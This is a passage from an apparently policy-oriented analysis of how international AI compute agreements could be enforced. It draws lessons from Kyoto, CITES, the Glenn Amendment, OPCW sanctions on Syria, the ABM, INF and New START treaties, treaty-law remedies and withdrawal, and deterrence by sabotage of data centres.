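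Countries that stayed in Kyoto could easily avoid the penalty by buying emission units, each worth one tonne, from one another. Carbon Market Watch (2013) put the surplus from the first period at over 13 billion units, of which Russia alone held 5.8 billion. Former communist countries had received limits well above their emissions because their industries had already shrunk. The 100 million tonnes in the example are less than 1 per cent of this surplus. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016), found that all 36 countries that took full part met their obligations, nine of them only by using units from abroad. The threat of a deduction may have encouraged those nine to buy, but no country has incurred the penalty.

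The enforcement branch did use a smaller penalty, which was to suspend a country's right to trade units if it kept poor emissions accounts. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) covers the branch's first two cases, Greece and Canada. The branch suspended Greece in April 2008 because of weaknesses in its emissions accounts and restored its rights that November. Canada was late in setting up its register of units but got it working in time, so the branch dropped the case. The branch later suspended Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania, and restored each country's rights within a year.

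Canada fixed its register when it faced a small penalty but left the treaty when it faced a large one. The size of the penalty only partly explains this, because the register was also far easier to fix than national emissions. A ban on trade with countries outside the treaty, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, would have given Canada more reason to stay.

### Closing the market for wildlife

CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, works mainly through export permits. If a country breaks the rules, the Standing Committee can recommend that other parties stop importing one species, or all the wildlife the treaty covers, from that country. Importers can do this at their own borders without that country's consent. According to a CITES press release in African Elephant Journal, *CITES conference to strengthen wildlife trade rules*, countries first get technical help, and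 suspensions follow if necessary.

Some triggers require little judgement, such as the one applied in early 2016, when 14 CITES parties had 60 days to file overdue annual reports or face possible suspension, according to Save the Elephants' *CITES committee deploys trade bans, eyes September meet*. Other triggers require biological evidence. The Democratic Republic of Congo lost its trade in African grey parrots because it had ignored export quotas and lacked data on the birds' numbers.

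In January 2018, 66 combinations of a species and a country were under suspension, according to a CITES document. That figure covers only suspensions under the procedure for checking whether trade is sustainable, not those for missing reports or inadequate laws. A later overview, CITES's *Review of Significant Trade in specimens of Appendix-II species*, counts 91 combinations going through the same procedure, but many cases under review involve no suspension.

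The evidence on whether countries return to compliance is mixed. The committee recommended a halt to all CITES trade with Thailand in 1991 and with Italy in 1992. Both strengthened their laws and regained their trade within about a year. Other suspensions have lasted more than ten years, and some more than 20. When the CITES secretariat asked the countries concerned, they often said they wanted the suspensions lifted but lacked the money or technical skills to do what the treaty's scientific committees had recommended. Of 24 parties with suspensions more than two years old, only four had laws generally thought adequate, and five had filed no annual report since 2010.

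Those 24 parties are only the ones whose suspensions lasted, so we can't use them to estimate what share of countries reform. They do suggest why some stay suspended. Thailand and Italy could reform by passing a law, but a country that has to count a rare animal across thousands of square kilometres needs money, which the suspension doesn't provide and may even reduce. Even if the government doesn't reform, a suspension can protect the animals unless smugglers replace the legal traders. Similarly, a halt to chip deliveries could limit what a violator can train even if it never changes its policy.

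### Can a legislature bind itself?

Under the Glenn Amendment, if the US president determines that a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers has set off a nuclear device, he must report this to Congress and impose sanctions "forthwith". According to *Nuclear Sanctions* (Grimmett, 2001), the United States must end most aid, arms sales and military financing, refuse government credit, oppose loans from international institutions such as the World Bank, forbid American banks to lend to that country's government, and block some technology exports. Humanitarian aid and food are exempt. The president can delay the sanctions once, for 30 days while Congress is in session, but he can't waive any of them at the outset on his own authority.

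India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* describes the outrage in Congress, where members called for the sanctions at once. President Bill Clinton made his determination on 13 May. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May, and Clinton made the same determination on the 30th. No president had used the law before, and he didn't take the 30-day delay in either case.

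Congress then spent the next three years undoing what the law required.

| Date | Change | Time since India's sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 1998 | Congress exempts government financing for food exports | 2 months |
| 21 October 1998 | Congress lets the president waive some sanctions for one year | 5 months |
| October 1999 | Congress lets him waive them without a time limit | 17 months |
| September 2001 | President George W. Bush waives the remaining Glenn sanctions | 3 years and 4 months |

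American farmers had the most immediate complaint, because the sanctions exempted food but not the government credit that helped Pakistan buy American wheat. The Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt the credit too. The White House's *Easing of Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (November 1998) attributed the first waivers to positive steps by both countries on nuclear proliferation. The final waivers came shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, even though neither India nor Pakistan had given up its nuclear weapons.

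Congress could bind the president but not itself, because in American law a later statute overrides an earlier one. A later statute can even override an earlier treaty in domestic courts, although the United States would still be in breach internationally. If Congress passed a law requiring a halt to chip sales after a violation, chip companies would ask for exemptions, as farmers did. Still, the sanctions law forced Clinton to act within days, and most of the sanctions lasted at least five months. A compute violator can finish a banned run before Congress can pass its first exemption, so a law could matter even if Congress later weakens it.

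The Glenn Amendment has no procedure for ending sanctions once a country improves its conduct, so any relief required new legislation. Grimmett compares it with another section of the same 1994 act, which sanctions people who finance nuclear proliferation. The president can end those sanctions after 12 months by making certain determinations. If the Glenn Amendment had included a minimum period and conditions for relief, Congress would probably have had less reason to give the president an open-ended waiver.

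An older law on Pakistan, the Pressler Amendment of 1985, stopped most American aid unless the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device, as the Arms Control Association explains. Presidents certified this until 1989, while Pakistan was helping the United States against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, although many officials doubted the certifications. In October 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, President George H. W. Bush said he could no longer certify it, and the aid stopped. A mandatory penalty leaves a president no choice of punishment, but a president who dislikes the penalty can still avoid making the finding that triggers it. Clinton couldn't do that in 1998, because India and Pakistan had announced their nuclear tests.

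### Syria loses its vote

In July 2020 the Executive Council of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three chemical attacks of March 2017, declare any weapons it still had, and clear up the gaps in its original declaration. The director-general was to report the result within 100 days. If Syria failed, the Council would recommend action to the conference of all the parties. Syria completed none of the measures.

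On 21 April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021). Eighty-seven countries voted for the decision, 15 voted against and 34 abstained, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia and China voted against it, but no country has a veto in the conference. The decision needed two thirds of the votes cast for or against and received 85 per cent. Quinn and Masterson (2021) note in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* that it was the first such suspension since the organisation began work in 1997.

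The deadline made it easy to tell whether Syria had complied, but the penalty still came nine months after the Council's request. Syria kept its membership and all its duties. According to Syria Direct, the organisation can't expel a member. Expulsion would also have been a poor penalty because it would have released Syria from inspections.

More than three years after losing its vote, the Syrian government had still completed none of the three measures, according to an OPCW report that Guterres (2024) passed to the Security Council in *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*. In November 2023, the conference had taken the stronger step of asking members to stop certain chemicals and equipment from reaching Syria. The vote was 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions, according to Newsday.

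Syria began to cooperate only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities opened sites, handed over documents and, in June 2026, added undeclared facilities and munitions to Syria's declaration. In the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Council credited the "new political situation" for the change after more than 11 years of obstruction. The suspension probably contributed little to Assad's fall, but it did keep his government from voting on its own case and from holding office in the body investigating it, which may be reason enough to have such a penalty.

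### Penalties that are cheap to impose

Governments most readily imposed penalties that did them little harm. Suspending Greece's trading rights or Syria's vote required no sacrifice from anyone else, and the threat to Mauritania would even have saved the fund money. The Glenn sanctions hurt American farmers, banks and exporters, who soon found allies in Congress. CITES penalties fall in between, since importers lose some trade but can usually buy animals or plants from another country.

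A penalty that does little harm to the parties imposing it still has to take away something the target values. Mauritania wanted the money, and Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine had units to sell, but Assad's government presumably cared more about winning a war than about a vote. A new AI inspectorate would have few benefits to withdraw at first, perhaps only votes, offices and access to other parties' reports. Members could give it more by creating a shared fund, common technical services or easier chip licensing for parties in good standing. Suspending a party would then deprive it of something valuable without requiring the others to give up profitable trade.

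### Several small steps or one large one

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation for generations. She found that they often started with a small penalty and increased it for serious or repeated violations. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás examined 91 later studies and found that her principles, which include graduated penalties, were well supported overall. These studies compare communities as they are, so it is difficult to tell whether small penalties create cooperation or whether cooperative communities don't need large ones.

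Research on economic sanctions suggests the opposite. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues rated 204 sanctions episodes from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the senders wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an episode as a success if the two ratings multiplied to at least 9. By this measure 34 per cent succeeded, including about half of those with modest aims. They advise governments to impose sanctions at full strength from the start, because a slow build-up gives the target time to find other suppliers.

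The success rate depends heavily on judgement. Robert Pape, in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), re-examined the 40 successes among 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He concluded that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. Both counts leave out governments that behaved well because they expected sanctions. Nicholas Miller looked for these in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). His statistical analysis found that countries that depended on the United States were less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes after American sanctions became a credible threat in the late 1970s. The governments that went ahead anyway tended to have little to lose, which is one reason sanctions so often seem to fail once imposed.

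Miller's argument is the best case for mandatory penalties. The Glenn Amendment did not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons, even though detection was certain, the penalty was nearly certain, and Pakistan had seen the United States punish India two weeks earlier. But it may have discouraged other governments, which never had to be punished. Miller couldn't assign countries to sanctions at random, so other changes during the period, such as the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, may explain part of the result.

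Researchers can test penalties on people by random assignment. In Hawaii, a programme called HOPE promptly jailed people on probation for a few days after each failed drug test or missed appointment. Hawken and Kleiman, in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (2009), randomly assigned 493 people to HOPE or ordinary probation. After a year, police had arrested 21 per cent of the HOPE group for new crimes, against 47 per cent of the others. Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues tested the same approach on about 1,500 people at four sites on the American mainland and found no significant overall reduction in new arrests (*Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, 2016). Quick and certain penalties therefore don't work everywhere, even for individuals under a court's control, and no court has comparable power over a large state.

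Graduated penalties limit the harm from mistakes. Suppose a schedule has three steps and each requires a new, independent finding. If inspectors wrongly find against an honest party 5 per cent of the time, the probability that it reaches the third step is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If they catch a persistent cheat 90 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.9³, or 73 per cent. A severe third step would therefore rarely affect an honest party, provided that the findings are independent.

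But if each step lasts 30 days, a violator with a large cluster could finish a banned training run during the first one. It might also respond to that step by stockpiling chips. Drafters could let the starting step depend on the violation. A late declaration would first bring a reminder and an offer of help, while strong evidence of a large undeclared cluster would lead straight to a halt in deliveries.

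### Getting back to good standing

The conference's 2021 decision on Syria said the country would regain its rights once the director-general reported that it had completed all three measures. This demanding condition was sensible while Assad was in power, but it became awkward when a cooperative government inherited the penalty, because finding and destroying a previous government's hidden weapons can take years. As of 29 June 2026, 19 of the 26 issues the inspectors had raised were still open, according to Abdulghany in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

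The members bypassed their own condition for restoring Syria's rights. In OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the conference allowed the Council to restore them on the basis of "any progress made" and added that this set no precedent. The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, according to *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026). Syria's obligations and the investigations continue. The decision was reasonable, but another suspended government may now ask for the same leniency despite the statement about precedent.

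A compute agreement could specify from the start how penalties would be lifted in stages. A party that opens a hidden data centre to inspectors might regain its vote at once, half of its chip deliveries after the inspectors have counted the chips, and the rest after they have accounted for the training runs. When the condition for relief is simple, such as filing a missing report, the penalty could end on the day the secretariat receives the report.

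Deciding when to lift penalties for serious violations will take more judgement. If the decision requires a unanimous vote, one hostile government can keep a reformed party under penalty indefinitely. A president who can waive the penalty alone may do so in exchange for help with something else, as happened with Pakistan in 2001. The parties could instead have the inspectorate certify that the violator has met the conditions, after which the penalty would end unless a majority voted within 30 days to keep it.

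## What a party may do alone: suspension, countermeasures, withdrawal and force

Those penalties relied on clauses that governments had written beforehand, or on bodies that could still meet and decide. A compute agreement might have neither, because the negotiators couldn't agree on penalties or because the accused party has stopped the inspectorate from working. General international law then determines what an injured party may do alone. It allows many responses, but most are too slow or too weak to stop a training run.

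### The law when the agreement is silent

A government can recall an ambassador, cut off aid or stop selling goods that it never promised to sell. Lawyers call such unfriendly acts retorsion, and they need no justification because they break no obligation. But if a compute agreement promised chips as a reward for accepting limits on training, stopping those deliveries would be a breach unless another rule excused it.

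Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a "material breach" by one party entitles others to suspend the treaty or, in some cases, to end it. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". A banned training run would meet this test, unlike a register filed two weeks late. A refused inspection might or might not meet it, so drafters would benefit from listing the provisions they consider essential.

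In a two-party treaty, the injured party can suspend or end all or part of the treaty. If there are more parties, the others can do this together only by unanimous agreement, so one party friendly to the violator can block them. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party can also suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". Lawyers' usual example is disarmament treaties, and a limit on AI training is similar, since each government holds back only because the others do.

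This last right could undo a compute agreement. If one country secretly exceeds the limit, every other country may lawfully stop observing it, so one banned run could lead to several more. The threat might deter a government that fears its rivals' models more than it wants its own. If deterrence fails, carrying out the threat would bring about the runs that the parties signed the agreement to prevent. Since Article 60 also permits partial suspension, an injured party could instead keep to the limit and withhold only benefits, such as promised chips.

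The procedure is slow. A government that invokes Article 60 has to notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months. If one of them objects, they have a year to settle the dispute before any of them can start conciliation. Choosing the five conciliators can take four months, and they then have a year to report. The parties might therefore receive a non-binding recommendation more than two years after the objection. The three-month wait can be shortened in cases of "special urgency", which would presumably include a training run due to finish in three days.

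A government can also lose its right to invoke a breach if it knows the facts and carries on as though the treaty were working normally. A government that chooses not to respond to a violation for diplomatic reasons should therefore reserve its rights in writing.

The other rule permits a state to respond to another state's breach with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in Articles 49 to 54 of its rules on state responsibility. The rules are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as binding custom. A state that takes countermeasures leaves the treaty in force and temporarily stops performing one or more of its duties towards the violator, which don't have to be the duties the violator broke.

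Countermeasures must aim to make the violator stop and repair the damage, not to punish it. The injured state must first demand compliance, announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate. It can skip the announcement if it must act urgently to preserve its rights, for example by freezing assets before their owner moves them. It should choose reversible measures as far as possible. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights, and any breach of a duty it owes to an uninvolved state remains unlawful. The countermeasures must end once the violator has complied.

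Countermeasures must also be proportionate, which is hard to measure. In 1978 a tribunal considered France's refusal to let the airline Pan Am change planes in London on its way to Paris. The United States had responded by moving to stop Air France's flights to Los Angeles. This would have cost the French more than their refusal cost Pan Am, but the tribunal accepted it because an important principle of air transport policy was also at stake. In 1997 the International Court of Justice considered a case in which Hungary had unlawfully abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, and it ruled that Czechoslovakia's response, diverting much of the river for its own use, was excessive.

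Under these standards, a party could probably respond lawfully to a refused inspection by pausing promised chip deliveries for 30 days. It probably could not lawfully respond to a banned training run with one of its own, because a training run is hard to reverse and a second one would also wrong the parties that had kept to the limit.

Two features of the law favour the violator. First, a government that takes countermeasures after misreading the evidence commits a breach itself, which should worry anyone relying on a suspicious power reading. Second, countermeasures must stop if the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides. A violator could finish its run in three days, go to court and demand its chips back while the judges deliberate. The court might order interim measures instead, and the violator loses its protection from countermeasures if it obstructs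 the case. Drafters could avoid this second problem by stating that the agreed penalties continue during any proceedings.

### What advance consent adds

States can replace almost all of these rules by treaty. A treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60, and the International Law Commission's rules also allow special rules to override them. WTO members have used this freedom to restrict themselves by requiring permission before they retaliate. A compute agreement could instead make retaliation easier. For example, a clause might allow any party to suspend chip deliveries for 60 days if the inspectorate certifies that another party has kept inspectors out for 72 hours.

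A party that accepts this clause consents in advance to the suspension, so imposing it is not a breach. The government imposing it doesn't have to offer talks first or defend the length of the penalty. If the trigger is the inspectorate's certificate, the clause can also protect a government that relies in good faith on a certificate that later turns out to be wrong. This might be the largest benefit, because under the ordinary law the accuser bears the whole risk of a mistake.

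| Remedy | What must happen first | What it allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | Nothing | Unfriendly acts that break no obligation | There may be little left to withdraw |
| Suspension under Article 60 | A material breach | Not performing all or part of the treaty | Usually three months' notice, and the training limit may go too |
| Countermeasure | Any breach that injures the state | Temporarily not performing duties owed to the violator | Notice, proportion, reversibility, no force |
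| Pre-authorised consequence | The trigger named in the treaty | Whatever the parties accepted | Fundamental rules and outsiders' rights |

Consent cannot bind a chip-producing country that hasn't joined, and it can't override peremptory norms, the small set of rules from which no treaty may depart. The Commission also left open whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures on behalf of others, describing the practice as "embryonic". This would matter if the violator bought its chips from a country it hadn't harmed. The parties could remove the doubt by declaring that a banned run injures all of them.

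The parties can also agree never to suspend certain duties in retaliation. Monitoring is the obvious candidate, because if two governments shut out each other's inspectors, neither can tell whether the other is still keeping to the limit. But few governments would keep admitting a rival's inspectors for long while that rival excluded theirs.

### A radar in Siberia

The United States and the Soviet Union promised in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 not to build nationwide defences against long-range missiles. Such defences would have needed large radars, which take years to build. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects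 in space, which the treaty permitted.

President Ronald Reagan's administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984 and dropped "almost certainly" a year later. The administration could have invoked Article 60's rule on material breach, but it stayed in the treaty and kept complaining. The Soviet Union complained in turn about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1988 the United States made any new treaty on strategic weapons conditional on the radar's removal. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed in September 1989 to dismantle it, and a month later admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty.

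The Soviet Union eventually reversed the violation without either side suspending its obligations. Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for better relations probably mattered more than the legal argument, though the American condition gave him a practical reason to give up the radar. The United States could wait six years because the radar was unfinished and it could monitor the work by satellite. Parties to a compute agreement could wait in the same way over a half-built data centre, but not once training had started.

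### The missile that ended a treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a forbidden cruise missile, but it gave few public details, partly to protect its intelligence sources. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. Russia at first denied having such a missile. After American officials publicly named the missile in 2017, Russia acknowledged it but insisted that its range was under 500 kilometres. Russia also accused the United States of violations, including missile-defence launchers in Romania that it said could fire cruise missiles.

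Years of talks failed to resolve the US complaint that Russia was violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal. Russia immediately suspended its own obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

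The United States followed the law of material breach fairly closely, and its NATO allies supported its finding, but Russia kept the missile. Suspension did free the United States to build similar weapons. Some American officials also wanted these because of China, which the treaty had never bound, so for them the end of the treaty was partly a benefit. A party to a compute agreement that has come to regret its own limits is likely to be similarly tempted to use a rival's violation as a way out.

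### New START and matching steps

Russia's suspension of New START in February 2023 shows how governments use countermeasures when they want to preserve a treaty. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) records that Russia's Foreign Ministry alleged a material breach by the United States. The ministry also claimed a "fundamental change of circumstances", arguing that the United States was seeking Russia's strategic defeat. Russia still promised to respect the limits on warheads and launchers.

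The State Department called the suspension legally invalid. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who negotiated the treaty, pointed out that it has no provision for suspension. That isn't decisive, because the general law of treaties lets a party suspend a treaty for a material breach or a fundamental change of circumstances. But Russia's second argument, that circumstances had fundamentally changed, was weak. The change must radically transform the duties that remain, and the war in Ukraine didn't alter the limit on warheads that Russia had accepted. A government also can't rely on a change that results from its own breach of an obligation to the other party, and Russia had started the war in violation of the UN Charter.

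No court ever ruled on this. Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023) notes that Russia is a party to the Vienna Convention, while the United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. Russia had also suspended a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007. The United States refused to recognise that suspension, but its refusal made no material difference to what Russia did.

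The American response in 2023 closely followed the conditions for countermeasures. According to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), the United States notified Russia beforehand and offered to reverse each step if Russia complied. It withheld its twice-yearly data in March, after confirming that Russia would not send its own, though in May it published the totals for its own forces, a small part of that data. In June it stopped its notifications about the status and location of missiles and launchers, barred Russian inspectors and withheld flight data from missile tests. It kept to the treaty's central limits and continued to announce missile launches under a separate agreement.

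The countermeasures failed in their legal purpose, which was to bring Russia back into compliance. An American official said in June that Moscow had "refused to change their current course", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. Russia had already given up most of what the United States was now withholding, so it had little more to lose. A stronger response might have persuaded Russia to comply, or it might have ended the limits early. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. The countermeasures did keep the United States from giving Russia information without getting any back, and they probably helped preserve the limits for three more years.

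### What the joint commissions could do

Each of the three treaties had a joint commission, which was most useful when both governments wanted an answer. In the 1970s, Soviet officials objected to shelters that American crews had put over missile silos because they blocked the view from satellites, and the United States made the shelters smaller. American officials complained that the Soviet Union seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, and the tests stopped. Neither side had to admit wrongdoing, because the meetings were private.

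The commissions could hear an accusation but had no power to rule on it. The INF Treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the missile dispute. New START's had met 19 times by February 2023, but Russia called off the November 2022 session four days before it was due to begin. The United States argued that the treaty required a session within 45 days of the proposed date and made no exception for bad relations. This argument seems right, but it didn't persuade Russia to return. A compute agreement would still benefit from a similar private forum for dealing with innocent errors.

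### Leaving to escape the penalty

A violator can also leave the agreement. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a party withdraw if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It has to give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons.

In March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The treaty doesn't mention suspending a notice and resuming it later, and many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security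 Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of the first North Korean nuclear test.

A party that withdraws remains responsible for its earlier violations. Under Article 70 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, it no longer has to perform the treaty, but rights and obligations that have already arisen remain. The Security Council affirmed this for the NPT in Resolution 1887 of 2009. The same resolution encouraged countries that sell nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer leaves or breaks its inspection agreement. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the IAEA, proposed that the Council go further and decide in advance that a country which leaves after a finding of non-compliance must keep admitting inspectors to the facilities it had built as a member.

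Governments could write such a rule into the treaty, without needing the Council. The European Convention on Human Rights has one, and its court can still hear cases about what Russia did before it ceased to be a party in September 2022. Russia ignores the judgments. Liability that survives withdrawal is therefore most useful when the other parties hold something the departing state wants, or when a later government wants to settle old claims. In a compute agreement, chips supplied under the deal could remain subject to inspection after a withdrawal, and the supplier could have the right to buy them back, though a government that left to avoid inspectors may refuse both.

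### How much notice

Notice periods vary a good deal.

| Treaty | Notice | Special condition |
|---|---|---|
| NPT, Biological Weapons Convention, New START | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| ABM Treaty, INF Treaty | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | No exit while the party is in an armed conflict |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | No exit before the end of 1936 |

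A long notice period gives the other parties time to prepare or to persuade the leaver to stay, while a short one reassures governments that they can leave quickly if circumstances change. The United States used the ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause in 2001 because President George W. Bush wanted defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states. It did not accuse Russia of any violation, and the treaty ended six months later.

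*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an agreement that caps training compute. This should let members leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about that long, though developers have planned for the largest data centres to take at least 12 months. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, roughly a quarter had shorter notice periods.

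The argument depends on how high the compute limit is. Finke assumes a limit so high that a banned run would need a whole frontier data centre. Under the example ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider with 1,000 H100-equivalents could finish a banned run in a month in an ordinary building, so the same reasoning would lead to a much shorter notice period. Reliable monitoring of outsiders' chips would allow a longer notice period, because members would see the danger earlier.

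Finke aims to protect members from an outsider, but members also need protection from one another. A withdrawing member remains bound during the notice period, though a violator is unlikely to obey the limit while it waits. Even a member that does obey can complete a banned run within days of the period's end if it already has a large cluster. The notice helps the other members only if they use the time, perhaps by stopping chip deliveries on the day they receive it.

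One answer is to let a government with a clean record leave after four months but hold one facing a complaint to the agreement until the case ends. The wait would have a maximum of perhaps a year, so that nobody could prolong it indefinitely by making new accusations. The armed-conflict condition in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a partial precedent, though no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty and no party has tried to leave.

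Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI. He points to disputes over exits from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. Under the Vienna Convention, a party to a treaty without a withdrawal clause generally can't leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In those cases, it must give 12 months' notice. A party could still claim a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider catching up would be a likely example. Leaving out the clause would make an exit harder to justify, but it might also discourage some governments from joining.

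### When force is lawful, and whether a state can consent to it

The UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, subject to the veto, and a state can defend itself against an armed attack. Many governments think self-defence also covers an attack that is about to happen. But training a model isn't an armed attack, even if its owner might later use it in one. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, arguing that it had to act before Iraq could build a bomb, the Council unanimously condemned the strike. Israel and the United States still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 without the Council's authorisation, so a state can't rely on the law alone to protect its data centres.

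A government can lawfully invite foreign troops onto its territory, as Mali invited the French in 2013. It is much less clear whether it can consent by treaty, years in advance, to an intervention it may oppose when the time comes. Supporters of advance consent argue that a state that has agreed to the intervention isn't a victim of unlawful force. Opponents answer that the ban on aggressive force is a peremptory norm, so a treaty that conflicts with it is void, and that the state must still consent when the troops arrive. The second view seems safer, because otherwise a weak government could sign away its successors' protection.

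Two treaties have tested the question. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed its constitution. Each reserved "the right to take action" if they couldn't act together, but only to restore the arrangement. In July 1974, five days after a coup backed by the Greek military government, Turkey invaded and cited this clause. The coup collapsed within days, but in August Turkish forces advanced again and ended up holding more than a third of the island, where they remain. The governments had never agreed whether "action" included force, and nobody had the authority to declare the task complete.

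The African Union's founding treaty is drafted more carefully. Article 4(h) gives the Union, not individual members, the right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, after a decision by its assembly of leaders. The assembly has never used this right. In December 2015 the Union's security council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and raised the possibility of using Article 4(h) if the government refused to accept it. Burundi's president promised to fight the troops, and the next month the assembly decided not to send them without his consent.

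African leaders were unwilling to send troops into a small country that had accepted the clause, so a similar clause is unlikely to work against a nuclear power. One draft AI treaty written by researchers nevertheless provides for "Protective Actions" against dangerous projects. Consenting in advance to steps short of force, such as letting inspectors seal a server room, would be legally safer and more useful.

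### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people expect states to use force or sabotage whether or not an agreement permits it, and want to base deterrence on that expectation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It argues that if one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals will disable the project, starting with espionage and covert cyberattacks and bombing data centres if necessary, and that states hold back because they know this. The paper recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see enough to avoid attacking by mistake.

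The advantage of such threats is that no one has to sign an agreement or win a vote. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a report from MIRI, accept that they could slow AI development with little cooperation. Their main doubt is whether frontier projects will stay visible to rivals, who can see and attack them today because training takes many thousands of chips. Security at the leading projects would also have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists yet weak enough to let foreign governments watch and sabotage those projects. That balance would be very hard to strike, particularly as companies improve their defences. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

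Other critics ask what exactly would provoke an attack, since AI systems usually improve step by step. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied later in 2025 that deterrence doesn't require perfect knowledge, since states already spy on one another's AI companies, and that the alternatives are worse. They have a point about certainty, because nuclear deterrence has also worked with vague thresholds. But a nuclear attack is hard to miss, whereas a government might learn of a secret training run only after it has finished.

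Deterrence also depends on the odds that sabotage would work. Suppose a government thinks its rival has a 70 per cent chance of discovering its project in time, and that sabotage would then succeed 60 per cent of the time. The rival has a 42 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6) of stopping the project, which leaves a 58 per cent chance of success. A government that weighs only these two outcomes will be deterred if the harm from failure would be more than 1.38 times the benefit of success. Losing a data centre is unlikely to be that harmful to a government that expects lasting superiority. A wider war might be, but the rival would then be threatening something it also wants to avoid.

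Sabotage may not gain much time either. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so an attack that only interrupts the run may set them back only a few hours. Destroying the chips or every saved copy would cause a longer delay, but it would be much harder to defend legally.

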